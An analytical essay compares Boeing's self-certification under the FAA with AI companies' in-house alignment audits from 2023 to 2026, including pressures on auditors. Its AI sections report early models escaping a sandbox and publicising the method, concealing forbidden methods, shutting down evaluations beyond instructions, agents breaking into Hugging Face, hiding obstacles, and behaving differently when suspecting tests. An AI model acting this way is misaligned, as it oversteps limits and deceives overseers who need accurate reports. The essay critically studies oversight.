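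The best figures on complaints come from DOT OIG (2024), the Inspector General's audit of Boeing's production. The FAA did not issue instructions for carrying out the interference provisions until September 2022, more than 20 months after the Act became law. Boeing had taken nearly six months on average to notify the FAA of an allegation, but after it published a revised procedures manual in June 2023, it did so within seven days.

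That was a clear improvement, but Boeing still left out details the FAA needed to judge the company's investigations, so the agency had to request them in writing and wait for an answer. In September 2023 the FAA also added a stage to its own review, extending the time allowed from 30 days to 75.

The auditors examined 34 allegations of undue pressure. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. A member who complained could therefore wait over a year for a decision, possibly while still working for the manager they had accused. Such delays would give other members little reason to think complaining was worthwhile.

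The number of allegations is a weak measure of whether interference was increasing. Complaints can rise because better procedures make people more willing to report, and frightened employees may not complain at all. The speed and quality of the investigations are more informative, and both were still poor in 2024.

### The first attempt to return powers

The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. Boeing's ODA otherwise continued, and its unit could still make findings on designs. The crashes had exposed a failure in design approval, but the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to give individual aircraft their final approval.

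In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to give Boeing this function back, saying that the quality of its aircraft had steadily improved over more than 900 inspections. DOT OIG analysed the 737 data and found that the average number of problems per inspection rose by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three more problems per aircraft over the period. This contradicts the officials' reason for the request, although the increase may reflect more thorough inspections rather than worse aircraft. For the 787, the officials had data from only three inspections.

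The managers who supported the request did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure. Yet FAA managers had told the auditors that members of Boeing's unit were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, because Boeing can't deliver an aircraft until it passes. When the unit did these inspections, Boeing could submit an aircraft at any time, leaving a member too little time to inspect it before the delivery date. The FAA had solved this problem for its own inspectors by requiring Boeing to schedule inspections in advance.

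The auditors also asked what criteria Boeing had to meet to regain its powers. The FAA replied that criteria existed but could not produce them. Supporters of the request had one good argument, which was that they could not find out whether Boeing's protections for unit members worked until its employees resumed the inspections. This was a reason to run a limited trial with clear measures of success, which the FAA had not yet designed.

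### The door plug

Senior officials had not decided on the request when, on 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an exit the airline doesn't need. The aircraft was at about 16,000 feet over Oregon with 177 people on board, and eight suffered minor injuries, CBS News reports. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug for repairs to damaged rivets, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Investigators never found the bolts, according to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

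The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) attributes the blowout to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. The board also found that the FAA had not ensured that Boeing fixed repeated problems with its procedure for removing parts.

The accident involved a mistake in assembly rather than a design fault like MCAS, and had little to do with delegation. Only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for 737s at the time, so one of them must have certified this aircraft. An inspector who looks at a finished aeroplane is unlikely to notice missing bolts behind a cabin wall. The accident is therefore a better argument for monitoring assembly than for having only the FAA issue the certificates.

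Safety management systems, another favoured remedy, also proved to have limits. Boeing had promised to introduce one in its 2015 settlement, and the Special Committee later recommended them for manufacturers in general. In 2009 Boeing had told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from such a system. The FAA approved Boeing's manual for the system in 2020 and audited it once, in June 2021, finding nothing unsatisfactory. But DOT OIG learned that Boeing handled factory violations through a separate quality system, which did not pass information to the safety management system. Boeing could therefore run a safety programme that the FAA had accepted but that did not receive the evidence of recurring mistakes.

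After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing's production of 737s and put more inspectors in its factories. But in September 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that Boeing personnel still felt they had to put production speed ahead of quality.

### Renewal in 2025

In October 2024 the Inspector General recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for returning powers to Boeing, including criteria from the team that oversaw the company's ODA. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025, but Boeing's whole authorisation was due for renewal four months earlier. In April 2025 Cantwell asked the FAA to explain whether and how Boeing had met the conditions in Won's letter.

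In May the FAA renewed the authorisation for another three years. The agency said it had monitored specific criteria and seen "improvements in most areas", according to a statement quoted by AirlineGeeks. The criteria included policies against interference and the unit's ability to audit itself, follow up the results and complete projects independently.

This was a weaker standard than Won's, which called for confirmation that the improvements were effective. A company can have a good policy against interference while its managers continue to interfere. "Most areas" also implies that at least one area had not improved, and the FAA did not specify in its statement whether that included interference.

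### Alternating weeks

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to observe critical stages of assembly, study trends, and check that employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July. Over the previous eight months, the agency had seen "comparable" production quality findings in Boeing's weeks and its own.

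The arrangement works as a simple experiment. Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's examined aircraft from the same production lines over the same months, so a gradual change in Boeing's quality would have affected both groups' findings about equally. If Boeing's inspectors had regularly missed defects that the FAA's caught, the findings should have differed. This comparison is much better evidence than officials had in August 2023, when they compared FAA inspections with earlier FAA inspections and misread the trend.

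How much better depends on what the FAA counted. If it compared the defects each group found during its inspections, similar numbers would suggest that the two groups looked equally hard. If it compared defects discovered later, similar numbers would suggest that they let through aircraft of equal quality. The FAA's announcement did not specify the measure, give any numbers or explain how close the results had to be to count as comparable.

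The experiment was also not blind. Boeing's managers knew which weeks were theirs and that the return of their powers depended on the results, so they had a strong reason not to interfere with unit members during the trial. That incentive is weaker now that Boeing has the powers back, so a good result under observation may not last. The FAA also reported no random assignment of aircraft to weeks, which would have prevented Boeing from choosing whether its more troublesome aircraft were presented in the FAA's weeks or its own.

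Rare faults are a further difficulty. Suppose that each group had certified 300 aircraft and missed no dangerous defect. By a common statistical rule, the 95 per cent upper limit on each group's rate of misses would still be about 3/300, or one aircraft in 100. That is far too high, but 300 clean results can't establish a lower limit. Eight months of inspections can show whether two groups deal similarly with common defects, but they reveal little about how reliably either group would catch a rare one, such as a missing set of bolts.

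Even with these weaknesses, the decision to return the certificates is defensible. The FAA had been using inspectors at the end of the production line, where they had not stopped the door plug from leaving the factory. Moving them to earlier stages could make the aircraft safer, if the FAA actually uses them there. The decision would be easier to judge if the agency published its figures and periodically repeated the comparison without warning Boeing.

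The July 2026 announcement gave no figures on interference. The 34 cases in the 2024 audit appear to be the most recent detailed public count, so it is unclear whether unit members face less pressure than they did. Comparable findings about aircraft are only indirect evidence of this. They would be reassuring if pressure normally led members to miss defects, but a member could also inspect an aircraft honestly and be penalized for it in the next salary review.

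The results are even weaker evidence of how Boeing's unit approves designs. Certifying a finished aircraft mostly means comparing it with a design that the FAA has already accepted, so a MAX with MCAS and its single sensor could have passed a flawless final inspection. The task recurs with every aircraft, and FAA inspectors can do it one week and Boeing's the next. A design finding, however, may be made only once. It can depend on a judgement about how pilots will react to a fault that nobody has yet experienced, and a mistake may take years to appear.

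FAA engineers could test design approvals in a similar way by repeating a random sample of the unit's findings before seeing its conclusions. They would need the data that Boeing's engineers used and the assumptions behind it. They would also need enough time and expertise to disagree, and managers who would support them when they did.

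## How AI companies came to audit their own models, 2023 to 2026

Boeing's representatives examined the 737 MAX on behalf of the FAA, which could refuse to certify the plane. When AI companies began examining their own models, no comparable authority reviewed the results. The companies chose what to test, who would test it and how much to publish.

### From a few pages to ninety

OpenAI tested GPT-4, released in March 2023, largely by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the company recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk. Only a short passage in the card covers what the model might do on its own initiative. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at both. The testers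 did not have access to the version that OpenAI released. Their team later became METR, which now tests models from several companies.

By May 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model's inclinations got less attention until May 2025, when Anthropic included a long alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had advised against deploying an early version of that model, even inside the company. Anthropic said it had largely corrected the behaviour before release.

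That September, alignment took up 65 pages of the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 44 per cent of the document. In April 2026, it took up about 90 pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model. That card has 245 pages, according to jc-aiwiki, a website with notes on the card.

By then Anthropic had also started publishing risk reports, beginning in February with its *Risk Report* (2026). A system card describes one model, while a risk report assesses the danger from all the company's models together, taking its safeguards into account.

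The alignment section of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument in eight claims. Three of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that their known faults are unlikely to do great harm, and that severe hidden misalignment in all situations is very unlikely. The argument resembles a manufacturer's showing of compliance more than a list of test results, because a reader can see which premises the conclusion needs.

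Anthropic bases its claim about hidden misalignment partly on its experience with earlier models. Boeing's engineers reasoned similarly when they treated MCAS as familiar because the KC-46 tanker already had it. This reasoning is sound only if someone checks how the new product differs from the old one. For an AI model, much of that checking happens during the alignment audit.

### Who assesses and who decides

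At Anthropic, subject-matter experts write up their findings and ask colleagues for comments. The material then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "the ultimate determination" of how the new model affects the company's risk assessment. In October 2024 Anthropic gave this post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. In its account of the process in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic does not disclose who the experts report to or whether any of them can delay a release.

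The officer's determination also covers less than a decision to release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was skilled at breaking into computer systems, and it states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. In the same account, Anthropic does not name the person who made this decision, the most important one about the model.

OpenAI has described its chain of command more fully. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

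However, the framework required this procedure for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and not for alignment. In September 2026 OpenAI described "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, so staff could not use the model until it had gone through the evaluation.

Google DeepMind has disclosed more about separating testers from developers. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), its report on the first Gemini models, describes tests that a group outside the development team ran for governance purposes. The group kept its test material secret and passed only general lessons to the developers, so they could not train the model on the answers. Under the February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal councils review the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability,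 but the framework does not name a person who signs the conclusion.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) describes five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own circumstances. A model that fails these tests probably could not carry out a secret plan even if it had one. Showing this is easier than showing that a model has good intentions, but the argument no longer holds once a model passes the tests.

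### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Anthropic saw early in the training of Mythos Preview that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to ensure the model would not damage the company's own systems. According to the notes on jc-aiwiki, it ran about a dozen checks in parallel. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

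Anthropic published the full assessment on 7 April, six weeks later. In that time, staff and some outside pilot users used versions of the model that only partly resembled the final one. An aircraft maker can usually keep an uncertified design away from passengers, but an AI model can do harm inside the company that is testing it, for example by deleting data or leaking secrets. The first users therefore depended on the day-long review rather than the full assessment.

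Most results in the card come from the final version, and Anthropic identifies the exceptions. Some slower tests, such as ones where biologists tried to get dangerous help, used an earlier version without its safeguards. Anthropic compared the two versions' scores on automated tests to show that their abilities were similar.

The alignment evidence came from several places:

- reports from staff and pilot users, and automated monitoring of their sessions
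- a review of training for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly
- simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour
- experiments on particular faults, such as destructive shortcuts and dishonesty
- examination of the model's internal activity, to look for signs of deception that its text did not reveal

The worst incidents involved early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It found a way onto the open internet and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

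Another early version came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method its instructions prohibited. It reasoned that its own answer should not be suspiciously accurate, so it worked out a separate one instead of reporting this. In a third case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite a warning to be careful.

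Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated audit had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred. The audit was also probably too small to catch rare cover-ups. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, puts it at about 2,300 sessions across 1,150 scenarios. Monitoring of real work found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If the rate in the audit had been one in a million, 2,300 sessions would have had less than one chance in 400 of producing a single case.

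The audit's scenarios are meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate should be higher there. Still, a behaviour this rare is much more likely to appear in millions of ordinary sessions than in a few thousand tests, even carefully designed ones, but by then the model is already in use.

Outside organisations, including government bodies, examined the model for risks of cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Outside testers reported that it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. Anthropic says it took outsiders' results into account, but does not say that any outsider had to approve its conclusion.

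Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because a more capable model does more damage when it misbehaves, and people give it harder work with less supervision. The company rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It was "fairly confident" that the early versions had been trying to complete their tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goals.

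Anthropic published the detailed argument for that rating on the same day, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days later it corrected the document, clarifying, among other changes, that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. This correction was significant because a safety argument that relies on monitoring is weaker if nobody has tested the complete system.

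Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both the incidents and the correction, whereas Boeing kept its test pilot's slow reaction in internal documents for years. But readers of the card know only about the problems Anthropic found and decided to describe.

### Models that audit models

In an automated audit, one AI model plays the user in many situations, and another reads the transcripts and scores the behaviour of the model being tested. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that lets outsiders run similar audits.

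Anthropic also uses Claude to investigate past incidents. One investigation covered four cases in which Claude had taken part in a cybersecurity test that was connected to the real internet. The test's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it. To look for other cases, Claude read 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had picked out because they might involve internet access. It found the four known cases and no others as serious.

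A person reading one transcript a minute would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read all 9.2 million, so the practical case for using a model is strong. Finding the four known cases shows that the method can work. It is weaker evidence that the method would find incidents of a kind nobody had seen, because Claude might not recognise them either.

The examiner and the examined model also come from the same company and may have learned the same habits. If both have learned to accept a shortcut, the examiner will tend to score it as harmless. The August risk report even includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. This review is hardly independent, though it may catch errors in the reasoning.

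### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models changed once during 2026, or twice if one includes a mistake.

| Month | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | System card for Claude Mythos 5 | Very low, after a correction |
| August | Risk report | Low |
| September | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
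| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

In the June card, Anthropic (2026) first rated the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, then corrected the summary to "very low". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which also describes a more powerful model that Anthropic was keeping for itself. In the September card, Anthropic repeats the "low" rating and attributes it to increased uncertainty after those incidents.

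The words are hard to interpret because, unlike Boeing's failure categories, they have no numerical limits attached. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, thinks Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He still tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, and says the method leads to good decisions most of the time (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

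Mythos 5.2 appeared on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model, with stronger safeguards in the version for the general public. Anthropic tested whether the model would respect limits by putting it in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

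That is a reduction of more than 90 per cent in about five months. The improvement over Anthropic's other recent models is much smaller, since Opus 5.5 did the same thing in 3.3 per cent of scenarios. The test measures how often the model crosses a boundary when it easily can, so 3.1 per cent is not an estimate of how often it does so in ordinary work.

METR tested the model's abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested its alignment. Earlier, in September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing for the first time. The FAA can inspect Boeing's facilities and records at any time, but the institute's early access to Anthropic's models apparently depended on the company's cooperation.

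### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI built a test based on this incident for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The test checked whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra never did, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases when run without its usual safeguards. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model.

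Apollo Research found signs that the model suspected a test in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model reasoned at length, Forkast reports. Apollo wrote that low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Transformer quotes this remark, along with OpenAI's admission that it would probably not catch the model secretly underperforming in tests.

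OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. It also explained how the test based on the July incident related to the model's training. This matters because a model trained on similar problems may have learned to pass them without becoming more careful in general.

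In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had kept it from completing a task properly. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent. Customers who use the model without such instructions may not see the same reduction.

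The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in a separate review, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Like Anthropic's card, it combines good results with reasons to trust them less. The two companies used different tests, so readers can't use the percentages in their cards to tell which model is safer.

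### When the model suspects a test

An honesty test reveals little if the person or model being tested knows about it and wants to pass. By late 2026, leading models very often suspected that they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

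Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower, at 43 per cent, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but it measures something different. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity, and counted only the audit sessions in which awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice. It can't rely on the model's written reasoning alone because, as it had noted about Mythos 5, a model does not always write down its suspicion that it is being tested.

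The LessWrong user cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that if the awareness shaped what the model did in 43 per cent of sessions, readers need to know in which direction and by how much. The card offers little or no estimate of either.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of test sessions and suspects a test in a fraction *s*. In the worst case it behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, so all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining sessions. Its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing is then

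*r* / (1 − *s*)

If *r* is 3 per cent and *s* is 43 per cent, the result is about 5 per cent, not much higher than *r*. If *s* is 96 per cent, the result is 75 per cent. The same good score could therefore come from a model that almost never misbehaves or from one that usually does when it thinks nobody is checking. These figures are only illustrative, because the 3.1 per cent and the 96 per cent come from different tests, and a model that considers that it might be in a test may well behave the same way it would have otherwise.

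If an auditor looked only at the sessions without suspicion, 4 per cent of 1,000 sessions would leave 40. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour would be about 7 per cent. Those sessions may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having the easiest tasks.

Another method is to suppress the internal activity associated with suspicion and rerun the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, deception increased slightly more than it had in earlier models, but the company considered the effect modest. This is evidence against the worst case, but it depends on having found the right internal activity and on the suppression not disturbing the model in other ways.

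Researchers at the UK institute expected the problem to spread. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities about how audits, monitoring and incident investigations could become harder. Realistic tests help, but only if the model cannot distinguish them from real use, and it may have a great deal of information about how companies test models.

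Aviation had a similar problem with its test pilots, and the FAA's guidance included a four-second delay to correct for it, though the delay had a weak basis. Alignment auditors have no agreed correction for a model's suspicion, so when they conclude that a risk is low, they have to decide for themselves how far to discount a good result.

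## Do in-house AI auditors face the pressures Boeing's representatives faced?

In-house auditors at AI companies face most of the pressures that investigators found at Boeing, and some look stronger. These pressures could push an auditor's judgement in the company's favour. Boeing's representatives had room to be lenient when they judged an engineering analysis, and AI auditors have similar room when they decide how far to discount a good test result. But much of the evidence about AI companies concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from people who left the company unhappy or were dismissed.

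| Pressure | For AI auditors, compared with Boeing's representatives | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, equity and promotion | Stronger for staff with valuable shares | A dismissal can cost far more than a salary |
| Release schedules | Stronger | Companies test in days or weeks and release several models a year |
| Appointment of the checker | Stronger | No outside body approves the choice |
| Access to an outside authority | Stronger | No authority exists to receive a finding, and the employer controls contact with outside testers |
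| No duty to report what no rule names | Similar, but it covers more | AI has fewer rules |
| Changes after review | Stronger, but retesting is easier | Models change more often than aircraft designs |
| Managers overruling experts | Unknown | Companies rarely publish internal disagreements |

### Pay, equity and promotion

The FAA's expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against representatives through salaries and furlough rankings. AI companies likewise control their in-house auditors' pay and promotion. They also pay many employees partly in shares or rights to shares, which can be worth more than their salaries.

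In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and that he had not known about the clause that allowed this and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

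If Altman was right, OpenAI never carried out this threat. An employee who first saw the clause on leaving could not have softened earlier audits because of it. But the clause could have kept former auditors quiet about what they had found, and outsiders often learn about a company's safety work from former staff.

Equity can also influence people who stay. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor holds a $2 million share grant and that delaying a model would reduce the company's value by 1 per cent. An honest finding that caused the delay would cost the auditor $20,000, while being dismissed with half the shares still unvested would cost $1 million. Fear of dismissal is therefore probably a much stronger influence than concern about the share price.

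AI safety researchers can often find similar work elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes leaving Anthropic in late August and preparing to join METR. Specialists in certifying large airliners have fewer potential employers in the United States. AI auditors therefore have less reason to fear unemployment, though a new job doesn't replace the shares they lose.

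### Release schedules

Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and FAA managers thought pressure on Boeing's inspectors was most likely just before delivery. AI auditors also do much of their work just before a release.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied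 that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable for some tests. An automated audit can run thousands of conversations overnight, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing a company has done. But automation doesn't help people notice behaviour they had not thought to test for. The worst incidents with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occurred during long sessions that Anthropic's automated audit imitated badly.

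Auditors can also be short of computing power. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people, he said that the company had deprived the team of resources and broken a public promise of computing power. His complaint was about research more than audits, but an auditor without enough computing power has to choose which tests to drop, just as one without enough time does.

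Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had a more efficient aeroplane. Benton thinks competition similarly pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety. The MAX took about five years to certify, while Anthropic published system cards for three Mythos models between April and September 2026. In-house auditors therefore face deadlines much more often than Boeing's representatives did. However, shorter testing is stronger evidence that auditors had less chance to find problems than that they played down the ones they found.

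### Appointment of the checker

Before 2022, Boeing could appoint experienced representatives without the FAA's agreement. AI companies still choose their own auditors, and no outside body can reject a candidate or object when a company reassigns an auditor.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the teams that do this work. In 2024 it dissolved the superalignment team and, in July, reassigned Aleksander Mądry, head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who considered Mądry, at one point, the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split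 up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company had divided the work among other teams and called this streamlining before selling shares to the public. OpenAI disputed the report, saying it had not disbanded the team.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a commentary from June 2024, describes a pattern at technology companies. Executives give a safety team priority, lose interest as commercial incentives take over, and dissolve the team after someone complains in public. They then say its work is everyone's responsibility. The commentary cites earlier examples from Meta and Google, so OpenAI may be following an industry habit.

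After the MAX crashes, Boeing separated the management of its ODA unit from the design engineers to protect the unit's independence. An AI company that moves its auditors into product teams could improve their work, because they would see design decisions earlier and learn more from the developers. But the company would need some other way to protect them from managers who want to release the product.

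### METR's investigation at OpenAI

During the MAX certification, Boeing's representatives could go directly to the FAA office that supervised the company, but only on certain technical matters. An in-house AI auditor has no equivalent office. The nearest substitutes are government institutes and private organisations such as METR, which mostly depend on the company for access.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates how far that dependence extends. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, although the original plan was for two (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In early August, OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions about the data. It invited them again in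 mid-August, after they had described gaps in the transcripts, and supplied a fuller set.

They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They could not read all this themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

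OpenAI set the investigators' scope, which excluded the company's own investigation, its plans to prevent another attack, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators could always describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so.

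Critics described the scope as narrower than it officially was. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of events between 7 and 13 July only, and Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), citing the *New York Times*, complained to Altman that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied only one week of data. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The critics were therefore wrong about the agreed period but close to right about which transcripts the investigators saw.

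The limits mattered because the agents were also active elsewhere. Blumenthal wrote that other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. Investigators who rely on a company's data can easily miss evidence that the company did not collect or chose not to share.

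Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that a difficult investigation could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. These concerns affected some of their choices about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. They felt a mild version of the pressure on a Boeing representative who wants to keep working with the same managers, even though OpenAI did not employ them, set their pay or threaten them.

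The terms can be even stricter for a test before release. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers could at least see that the company had a say in the text. They usually can't see this when an in-house auditor writes a system card.

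### The dismissals of October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees about a month after METR's report appeared. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment evaluations, had also taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

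OpenAI accuses the three researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information and breaking its trust. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations of clear policies. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

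The three employees gave different explanations for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni said he believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

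Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning people can follow what they are doing. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says an executive had given her access to the recruiting email account, and that the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

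The three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's latest model architecture to The Information, a technology news outlet. They say they had heard rumours about a memo at board level, but that nobody had raised it with them or given them a chance to respond.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may legitimately restrict information about security weaknesses or unreleased models, even when it has invited an outsider to investigate. It may also have evidence it cannot publish without revealing more about its staff or secrets. But Korbak's explanation is consistent with parts of OpenAI's. OpenAI could have objected to what he told METR, or how he sent it, without objecting to the investigation itself. If its rules were changing at the time, he could also have broken one while believing he was following normal practice.

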